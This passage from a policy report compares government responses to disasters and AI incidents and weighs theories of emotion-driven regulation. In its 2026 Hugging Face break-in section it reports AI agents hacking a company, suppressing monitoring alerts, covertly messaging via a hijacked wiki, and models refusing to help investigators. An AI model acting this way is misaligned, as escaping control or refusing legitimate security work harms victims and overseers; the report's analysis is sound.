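- **Three Mile Island (1979).** A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. About 140,000 people left the area, so there was no shortage of alarm. The United States changed its own rules and the industry set up a body to inspect plants, but no treaty followed, since the accident did not harm other countries.
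- **The ozone hole (1985).** Chemists had warned since 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful radiation from the sun. After scientists found the hole over Antarctica, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol within about two years. A framework for negotiation already existed, and the manufacturer DuPont was developing substitutes and came to support controls.
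- **Ebola (2014).** The epidemic in West Africa led to many calls for better cooperation but no new binding agreement.
- **Fukushima (2011).** It received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet it led only to a voluntary international action plan.

Chatham House, a British research institute, reached similar conclusions from the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. It studied them for lessons on international AI rules, using published work and interviews with experts. The financial crisis harmed all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and finance ministries and central banks already had the authority to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed new capital rules for banks, but poorer countries affected by the crisis had little say in these rules.

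WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it handles such attacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for responding. COVID-19 did far more harm than WannaCry, yet disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and competition for vaccines obstructed cooperation. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in 2025, and many of its commitments are weak. The scale of a disaster therefore seems a poor guide to how much governments will agree to do about it.

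### When crises lead to better rules

Balleisen and colleagues found that responses to crises ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stronger incentives, more disclosure, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. The response depends partly on features of the crisis, which Wiener (2014), one of the book's editors, listed in *Recalibrating Risk*. They include how many people suffered, how unexpected the event was and whether there was an identifiable victim or villain. Wiener also noted that an accident may seem more scandalous in a society that has become safer. If so, outrage is a poor measure of danger, because it can rise as accidents become rarer.

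The book's main recommendation is that governments set up permanent expert bodies before a crisis, so they are ready to investigate its causes and propose reforms. This fits Birkland's finding that hurried reports rarely contain real lessons. However, the recommendation is based on historical comparisons, and nobody has tested it by giving some governments such a body and others none.

In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland names four conditions that help turn awareness of a disaster into new policy: media attention, importance to a large part of the public, organised groups that campaign on the issue, and existing policy ideas. The table compares the five main cases on the last two conditions and on what is known about emotion in each.

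| Case | Time to new rule | Was a solution ready? | Organised advocates | Evidence of emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | About 8 months | Mostly, but the new-drug section was added later | FDA, women's organisations | Letters from the bereaved |
| Dog attacks | About 10 weeks | Not for the breed ban | Strongest for a different measure, the register | Inferred from headlines and haste |
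| 11 September | 6 to 10 weeks | Partly | Justice Department, among others | Measured, but not for these laws |
| Fukushima (Germany) | Under 4 months | Yes, the 2002 phase-out | Greens, anti-nuclear movement | Surveys of concern before and after |
| Chernobyl | 5 months | Yes, IAEA guidelines | IAEA, affected countries | None on the negotiators |

The American drug law was the slowest of the five responses and probably has the best reputation. It took so long partly because it was a large bill that had been argued over for years. The two fastest responses, on dogs and on surveillance, are the ones critics most often call ill considered. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason not to judge a government by how quickly it acts.

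In all five cases, investigators or the public knew the immediate cause within days or weeks. Knowing the cause helped governments act, but they still had to work out which rule to choose. A pit bull had injured Rukhsana Khan, but that did not mean banning pit bulls would reduce dog injuries overall. Officials might agree that advice from the insurer's chatbot put four people in hospital and still disagree about whether to regulate the underlying model, the insurer's testing or the managers who ignored the pharmacist.

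These histories also don't fit well with the prediction that angry people want punishment and frightened people want precaution. The public had someone to blame in 1937 and probably in 1991, yet the main results were two precautions, safety checks before sale and a ban on certain dogs. The people affected may have been more frightened than angry, but nobody can check that now. It is also possible that public emotion affected whether a law passed, while proposals officials already had did more to determine its contents.

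## How have governments responded to particular AI incidents?

In five prominent cases since 2023, governments made their first official response within about two weeks when they already had a suitable power or bill, and took months when they had to write something new. The response depended mostly on which office acted. Prosecutors sued, legislators proposed rules, and a licensing agency suspended a licence. Public fear or anger may have sped up some responses, but in most of these cases nobody seems to have measured either emotion.

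### Five cases compared

The table shows the number of days between the public learning of the harm and the first formal step by any government. It sorts responses into four types: punishing whoever was responsible, restricting what a system or company may do, requiring companies to disclose information, and studying the problem.

| | Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Imitation Biden calls, 2024 | Sexual deepfakes, 2023–26 | Chatbots and teenagers, 2024–25 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
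|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet | Calls urged voters to skip a primary | Fake nude images of girls and women | Suicides after long conversations with chatbots | Agents hacked a company; no reported injuries |
| Who got the blame | Cruise, and a hit-and-run driver | The consultant behind the calls | Classmates, app makers, X | Character.AI and OpenAI | OpenAI |
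| Measured public emotion | Fear of self-driving cars: 68% before, 66% after | None known | None known | None known | Anxiety often, anger rarely |
| First official act | 14 days | 1 day | About 8 months (US bill); under 2 weeks (Grok) | About 100 days (California bill); 10 days (letter to OpenAI) | 2 days |
| Type of response | Restrict, punish | Punish, restrict | Punish, restrict | Disclose, restrict | Study, punish; restrictions proposed |
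| Draft or power beforehand | Yes, permit rules | Yes, a 1991 law | Partly | Not before the first lawsuit | Partly |
| In force now | Lapsed when Cruise closed | Yes, though weaker in court | Yes | Yes | No new federal law |

### A robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

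Federal safety investigators opened an inquiry into Cruise two weeks later. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials said Cruise had first shown them video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis soon afterwards.

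California acted against one company and let its rival Waymo carry on in the same city, a narrow, punitive response of the kind the theory associates with anger. But the only regular surveys of emotion measured fear. In the American Automobile Association's annual surveys, 68% of drivers said in early 2023 that they were afraid of self-driving cars, and 66% said so a year later, after the accident. Despite this widespread fear, the state did not restrict the industry.

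A simpler explanation for the narrow response is that the department had power over permits, and only one permit holder was accused of hiding what its car had done. A regulator might have done the same without fear or anger.

### A president's voice on the telephone

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on automated calls. The ruling made most calls using such voices illegal without the recipient's consent.

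The FCC could act in 18 days because it was interpreting an old law and had opened an inquiry into AI and automated calls the previous November. Many Americans were also worried before the calls. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published that November, 58% expected AI to increase the spread of false information in the coming election.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The FCC fined him $6 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted him, but a jury acquitted him on every charge in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election because the Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, so the verdict may reflect that dispute more than any sympathy for Kramer. Still, this was the only one of the five cases in which ordinary citizens could decide whether to punish someone.

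The FCC's ruling still appears to stand, although the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the commission's reading of the 1991 law. The ruling covers only telephone calls, so it does not apply to a fake video of a candidate.

### Fake sexual images

In October 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, campaigned for a federal law. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

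The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Many states already had laws against sharing real intimate images, so Congress was partly extending an existing idea to a new technology.

A much larger incident began around the start of 2026, when users of Elon Musk's social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. India ordered X to act on 2 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok the following week. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation under a 2023 law on 12 January.

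Governments mostly used measures they already had. British ministers brought into force an offence of creating such images, which Parliament had passed the previous June. In Washington, the Senate passed a bill on 13 January to let victims sue the people who make the images. It had passed the same bill in 2024, but the bill died in the House. Both governments acted within a fortnight in January, though most of the drafting was more than a year old.

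A European Union (EU) disclosure rule has since taken effect. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that from 2 August companies and others who publish deepfakes must label them. A label helps a voter who might mistake a fake speech for a real one, but it does much less for a woman whose neighbours are passing round a fake nude picture of her. The rule was in the EU's AI Act long before the Grok scandal, so it's unsurprising that it fits the scandal poorly.

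### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for their son's suicide.

Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, about 100 days after the first lawsuit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and must remind users they know to be children to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue.

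Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day, saying it could end up barring children from such chatbots altogether. A few weeks later, Character.AI itself stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations, a bigger restriction than anything in the new law.

State officials could act partly because Congress had left them free to. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, Congress rejected a proposal in July 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Bonta had written to Congress to oppose it. He wrote to OpenAI ten days after the Raines sued, then became more conciliatory. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that after talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Bonta was "encouraged" and thought the company was working urgently on changes.

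The language in the legislature was angrier. A pending bill quoted by the law firm Kelley Drye (2025) called letting children use unsafe companion chatbots "a reckless social experiment". But a legislator's wording is a poor measure of public feeling, and no pollster seems to have asked people about their fear or anger over the deaths.

Harm to children may bring a stronger response whatever the emotion behind it. At a Dublin conference in June 2026, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and that she expected further incidents to lead to further regulation (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). Another speaker, Simon MacDougall, said that the biggest event is not always the one that leads to new rules, and that timing, media reaction and the way shocks combine also matter. Whitehead thought failures of banks and other infrastructure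 were the "least emotive" of the risks the panel discussed. A month later, the break-in at Hugging Face tested how officials would respond to an incident without a human victim.

### The break-in: bills and letters

Some security experts had long expected that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act, Fortune (2026) reported the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The next day, 23 July, members of the House of Representatives proposed two bills (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). One, from six members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order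 a company to shut a model down.

The details are in The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI would come under the bill, as would models whose training used at least $100 million of computing power. Officials could intervene if a model did any of the following:

- pursued a goal its developers had not intended
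- hid a capability from its monitors
- resisted being shut down
- killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage.

A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill exempts controlled red-team tests, in which staff deliberately provoke a system to find its weaknesses. The break-in grew out of a test that stopped being controlled, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill would have covered the early stages of the break-in.

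Lieu and Moran are unlikely to have worked out these thresholds in two days. They also cited researchers' discovery in June of a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency. The incident probably affected the timing of these proposals more than their content.

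Neither bill appears to have become law. In early September, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of any AI safety legislation before the November elections might be remote. Members of Congress have instead asked OpenAI for information. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing, noting that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. On 10 August, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, announced a letter from 28 more members asking for the agents' logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August without the logs, and Rep. Casar's office called the reply insufficient in a follow-up letter.

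Two senators followed in September. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about earlier containment failures and restrictions on the outside investigators, TechSpot reported. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with 16 questions. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and mentioned three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

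Hawley blamed a company and invoked an unpredictable danger in the same document, so an analyst could find support for classifying his response as either angry or fearful.

### The break-in: lawsuits

State attorneys general went further, which they have the authority to do. Fifteen of them, mostly from Republican-led states, told OpenAI to preserve its records and to protect employees who report wrongdoing, demands that prepare for punishment. As a precaution, they also wanted the company to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

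California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack by early September. He already had some leverage over the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety.

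Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls this a "public nuisance", a term in state law for conduct that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices.

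The attorney general was "encouraged" by OpenAI weeks after a family sued over a boy's death, but he later took the company to court over a hack with no reported injuries. He had more evidence by then, including OpenAI's own report that some of its agents had managed to suppress monitoring alerts, so the case does not show that he found the hack more upsetting. The deaths did lead to state lawsuits, but later. By November, Boone notes, at least eight states were also suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots.

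The two sides disagree about whether the attack was predictable and who is to blame, which are the judgments that separate fear from anger in appraisal theory. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented", and its spokesman told Boone that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI's account implies that the attack was hard to predict and that no one company is to blame. Bonta, by contrast, described the attack as "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

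### The White House in 2026

The Trump administration changed direction several times in 2026, and two of the biggest changes came before the break-in. In January 2025, Trump had revoked a Biden order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that lets companies submit such models for government review up to 30 days before release. It resembles the requirement he had revoked, except that it is voluntary (PPC Land, 2026). He had cancelled an earlier version more than a week before (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

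The order was a response to a capability rather than an incident. Anthropic's Mythos model had proved alarmingly good at finding security flaws in software. On 12 June, ten days after the White House had opted for a voluntary review, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both until 1 July.

The administration did much less about the break-in itself. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was "monitoring the situation", Reuters reported on 23 July. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration had alternated between doing too little, as with the break-in, and overstepping, as with the June suspension, according to CyberScoop. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, adds that Hugging Face had to use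 a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models kept refusing to help.

The June order gave officials 60 days to plan for the secure release of powerful models (Federal Register, 2026). The deadline fell around 1 August, eleven days after the disclosure, so anything officials did to meet it could look like a reaction to the break-in. The public can't easily check whether it was. IAPP reports that the administration has not released the framework and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has gone to court to obtain it.

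Trump discussed the danger of AI at length only after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown. On 14 September he published six posts calling fears that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. He called opponents of AI and of data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel".

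Trump's anger here was the clearest shown by a senior official in any of the five cases, and he directed it at the people giving the warning. Researchers who study anger after an incident usually assume that people are angry at whoever caused the harm. A leader can also be angry at those who say there is any harm, and that anger makes both punishment and precaution less likely.

His tone softened within weeks. On 29 September he said that leading companies had signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews of their technology (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 4 October, after meeting those companies' leaders, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay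 Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will head it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

In early November, Trump told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. It was unclear what level of safeguard he meant, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

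His rhetoric changed considerably between September and November, but his policy changed less. A voluntary accord and a task force are consistent with opposition to robust regulation, and neither binds a company to anything it has not agreed to. The change of tone could reflect public worry, since voters were naming AI as a priority more often as the 3 November elections approached. It could also reflect his meeting with the companies, his talks with China, or advice from his officials. Public evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct.

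### Other governments

The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The EU had set that date in 2024. The Commission unveiled its enforcement team two days earlier, and Fortune (2026) covered it in the context of rising fears about AI. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an association of small technology firms that called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and described Europe's response to the break-in as "silence". The Commission's AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

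The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not the incidents provoke fear or anger. OpenAI has filed a report about a separate incident in the spring, when its agents took over a disused German wiki and left messages there for one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

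The clearest step between governments has been a communication channel for AI incidents. The United States announced the channel and a dialogue with China on AI after a summit in September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the convention on early notification that followed Chernobyl, but it is not based on a binding treaty.

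Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Burnham suggested that these principles should come before a British AI law, so the international effort is, for now, a reason to postpone national legislation.

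### Does anger bring punishment and fear precaution?

If public emotion shaped these responses as the theory suggests, governments should respond with narrow punishment when an incident has an obvious culprit and with broad precautions when it doesn't. The Cruise accident and the imitation Biden calls fit this prediction reasonably well, because officials pursued a company or person who had behaved badly and the rules that followed were narrow.

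The chatbot deaths don't fit this pattern. Grieving parents publicly blamed named companies, but the main result was a set of precautions with a right to sue attached. The law on sexual deepfakes combines prison sentences for individuals with duties for platforms. The break-in had the least obvious human culprit of the five incidents, so by the same pattern it should have produced the most precaution. So far it has led to a lawsuit, many letters and two stalled bills.

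The break-in allows a better test than the comparison between cases because all these officials were reacting to the same event and roughly the same public. Attorneys general demanded records and sued, House members drafted a shutdown power, and the president called the fears a hoax before setting up a task force. One public mood can't explain all of these responses. Officials do answer to different voters, but attorneys general from both parties blamed OpenAI, which suggests that the powers of the office mattered more than the feelings of a particular electorate.

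That conclusion is tentative. As with the older disasters, emotion could still have affected whether officials acted at all. The polls after the break-in can't show whether it did, because pollsters rarely asked about anger.

Evidence of fear or anger has to come from a source other than the government's response, such as a survey, and preferably from before officials act. It is circular to infer from the responses themselves that California's suit was angry and the Kill Switch Act fearful, and then conclude that anger leads to lawsuits and fear leads to kill switches. In the Cruise case, a survey shows that fear hardly changed.

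### An incident that changed little

Like the histories in *Policy Shock*, the five cases can't show how often incidents lead to government action, since they were chosen because governments acted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, lists more than a thousand entries, and most of them led to no well-known law, fine or official inquiry.

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties who had become desperate about climate change had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot. Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation called the death a serious precedent and said it was essential to identify who was responsible. The company behind the app added a message directing users to help, but Belgium passed no law on companion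 chatbots in response.

The harm was the same as in the American cases, and the death came eleven months before Sewell Setzer's. But the victim was an adult, and the newspaper withheld his name. His widow is not known to have sued the company, while the American parents sued, spoke to reporters and testified before the Senate. Any of these differences might explain why the first death faded from public attention and the others led to a statute. Nobody asked people how they felt about the first death, so it may have frightened or angered them just as much.

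## Do swings driven by fear and anger help or hinder coherent governance?

Governments responded to the prominent AI incidents of 2023 to 2026 mostly with existing powers and bills. Such responses amount to coherent governance if governments treat similar risks with similar strictness, aim their rules at what causes the harm, and keep those rules working after the public loses interest. A regulatory swing, in which a government tightens rules quickly after an event and later loosens or neglects them, can fail in all of these ways. But without a shock, a good rule may never get past its opponents.

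Legal scholars and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether swings driven by fear and anger help or hinder coherent governance, mostly using cases from pollution, nuclear power and terrorism. Hardly any AI rules adopted after an incident are old enough to judge, so these arguments apply to AI only by analogy.

### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) made the best-known case against regulation driven by emotion. He argued that people who feel strongly about a possible harm focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. This differs from the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The heuristic can distort people's estimate of a probability, whereas people who neglect probability would react in much the same way whatever the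 estimate.

His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants imagined a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table gives the median amounts.

| Bad outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

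What people paid to avoid losing money roughly followed the odds. But they paid less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock when the risk was 99 times as large. If those payments had also followed the odds, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a near-certain shock would pay only about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one.

Sunstein's own experiment is less convincing. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and some students also read a gruesome description of the cancer. Without that description, the average payment rose from $71 at the lower risk to $194 at the higher one. With it, the average rose from $133 to $241. Sunstein stresses that the first increase is 173% and the second only 81%, but acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant.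 In dollars, the two increases were almost the same, $123 and $108. Across all the students, a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the payment, so the experiment better supports the simpler point that people respond too little to probabilities whether or not they are upset.

He also cites studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues that are closer to the case of anger about an AI incident. They compared nuclear waste, which they expected to provoke outrage, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. When the risk was identical, people saw the nuclear waste as much more threatening. Outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

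Sunstein concludes that voters who neglect probability may push governments into extensive regulation of very unlikely harms. Sunstein (2003) made the same argument about the legal response to terrorism in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*.

Neglecting probability can make people indifferent to a risk. In one study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on any one car trip was 0.00000025. People seem to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe", and a vivid event can move a risk from one group to the other even if its size has hardly changed. After an earthquake, for example, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply and then falls steadily as memories fade, and regulation can swing in the same way.

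This argument assumes that people are neglecting a known probability, but the probabilities of some AI harms are unknown. Participants in the shock experiment were given exact odds. An insurer could estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice, but nobody can estimate with similar confidence how often AI agents will cause a disaster. Sunstein accepts in a footnote that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. His criticism is therefore fair for familiar AI harms but much weaker for unprecedented ones.

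Focusing on the worst case can also lead a regulator to ban AI systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected losses. *Dark Speculation* (2025) defines a "red line event" as one whose expected cost would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI adoption, and considers what happens if the regulator greatly overestimates its probability or severity. Suppose an AI system would bring $5 billion in benefits but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a regulator that weighed only expected gains and losses would allow it. If a frightening incident leads the regulator to put the chance at 1 in 100, the expected loss appears to be $10 billion and the regulator bans the system. The public then gives up an expected net benefit of $4 billion. An underestimate of the same size would be just as costly when the true risk is high.

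### How alarm spreads

Probability neglect concerns individuals, but governments usually act when many people are alarmed at once. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007; first published 1999) describes how alarm can spread through an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible as more people express it. Some people who know little about a risk adopt the view that others seem to hold. Others keep their doubts quiet, or exaggerate their concern, to avoid disapproval. Both fill public discussion with the same examples, which then come to mind more easily.

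After the insurer's chatbot put four people in hospital, a patient might stop using a different medical chatbot because her neighbours had stopped. A doctor who thought the danger was small might say nothing, for fear of seeming callous. Neither would be acting irrationally, but the next person would hear only alarm.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Their examples include companies that publicise huge court awards to build support for limits on lawsuits, and environmental groups that cite Chernobyl in calling for tighter rules. They also say such campaigns often do good by overcoming public indifference, and that cascades have helped movements such as the struggle for black civil rights.

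A cascade explains how a belief spreads but does not show whether the belief is true. To call a cascade harmful, a critic needs separate evidence of the size of the risk, and experts dispute how large the risk from advanced AI is.

The 2026 polls don't look much like a cascade of belief, which should have made AI seem both more harmful and more urgent. Only the sense of urgency clearly grew after the break-in at Hugging Face, although a cascade could have happened earlier.

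### Overreactions that last

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studies what happens when excessive policies persist. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines a policy overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, where both costs and benefits can be objective or perceived. Including perceptions is realistic about politics, but it means that two people can disagree about whether a policy is an overreaction and both be right by the definition. A narrower test is whether the costs are out of proportion to the risk reduced, which at least gives them something to measure.

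In *Policy bubbles*, Maor (2014) describes self-reinforcing policy overreactions that last for years. Someone sees an advantage in a policy and rallies support for it, others copy them, and favourable news coverage raises expectations further. Governments then keep supplying more of the policy even if the problem is shrinking. Maor contrasts this with the usual "thermostatic" pattern, in which the public wants less of a policy once governments supply more. If opinion on AI follows the usual pattern, swings should partly correct themselves.

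Maor would identify a bubble by comparing spending on a policy with public concern, media attention and the severity of the problem, preferably over 50 years or more, and no AI law is close to that old.

Maor's examples of bubbles also complicate the case against excess. China's Great Leap Forward, the forced industrialisation of 1958 to 1961, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. But Maor calls the British railway mania of the 1840s a beneficial bubble because it left the country with a vastly larger network. That fits awkwardly with his definition, since a railway network is surely an offsetting benefit. Still, a policy can be excessive when a government adopts it and useful later. An AI testing agency that a government set up in alarm might also prove useful.

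Policy bubbles can last because their supporters protect them. *Towards a theory of policy bubbles* (2025) describes mechanisms that policy entrepreneurs use to stop officials, coalitions and oversight bodies from drifting away from a policy. The same mechanisms could protect a good AI rule from neglect or a bad one from repeal.

Emotion is not the only cause of disproportionate policy. Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders who are vulnerable to voters sometimes overreact or underreact on purpose. A calm minister might ban a chatbot to look decisive, or ignore a real danger because voters aren't interested. Fear and anger also don't always lead to more regulation. *Emotion-driven negative policy bubbles* argues that negative emotions can cause governments to do too little for long periods. President Trump's anger at people who warned about AI is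 a possible example.

### What emotions may notice

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale University, is among the scholars who reject the idea that emotion mainly hinders good judgment. He argues that fear and anger express people's values. Someone who is angry at the insurer for ignoring its pharmacist is judging how the company treated its customers, which an accident rate doesn't measure. In Kahan's view, an official who dismisses this anger as a miscalculation is overruling a moral opinion. He and his colleagues gave Americans balanced information about nanotechnology and found that people with different cultural values moved further apart. If emotion merely filled in for missing facts, the information should have brought them closer together.

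The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people perceive the moral features of a risk, including whether those exposed agreed to it and whether somebody else gets the benefits. She wants engineers and policymakers to draw on their own emotions as well as listen to the public's.

Sunstein agrees that governments should take special care over risks that fall mainly on poor or disadvantaged people. But he thinks that when the public and experts disagree, the public has often overlooked the facts or the odds. He also points out that fear is itself unpleasant, so a rule that mainly reassures people could be worth its cost if nothing else will calm them.

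Kahan and Roeser are most persuasive about integral emotion, which is a response to the risk being judged. Their arguments work less well for emotion that carries over to unrelated risks. It's hard to see, for example, what value people express when anger about terrorism changes their estimates of catching flu. Outrage can also be a poor guide to harm. People are less outraged when a biased algorithm rejects a woman for a job than when a biased manager does, though she loses as much either way. Kahan could reply that the manager's bad motive is an additional wrong. Even so, officials who used outrage as a guide would give less attention to the same injury when an algorithm caused it.

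Their weakest premise is that people can tell, soon after an incident, when an emotion reveals a wrong and when it distorts the facts. Even if people correctly identify who did wrong, that doesn't show which rule would prevent it from happening again.

### Rules that only a shock can pass

A more practical defence of emotion is that governments are already too slow to regulate risks. The companies that would have to pay for a safety rule are usually few and well organised, while the people it would protect are scattered and may not know they are in danger. A worthwhile rule can therefore stall for years, as the American drug bill did until the poisonings of 1937. In such cases, public alarm can correct the delay. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein himself says that reminders of real disasters make people far more likely to protect themselves.

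Fear and anger after a disaster can help pass a proposal that had been blocked, but a blocked proposal is not necessarily a good one. A disaster can also lead a government to adopt a hasty alternative to the measure campaigners had prepared, as happened to British campaigners for a dog register in 1991. Reform does not always need a crisis, since the American acid rain programme passed without one. A swing in public feeling can still be useful when a well-tested proposal is ready. For AI, that depends on what people have drafted before the incident.

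### How far one event should move a careful observer

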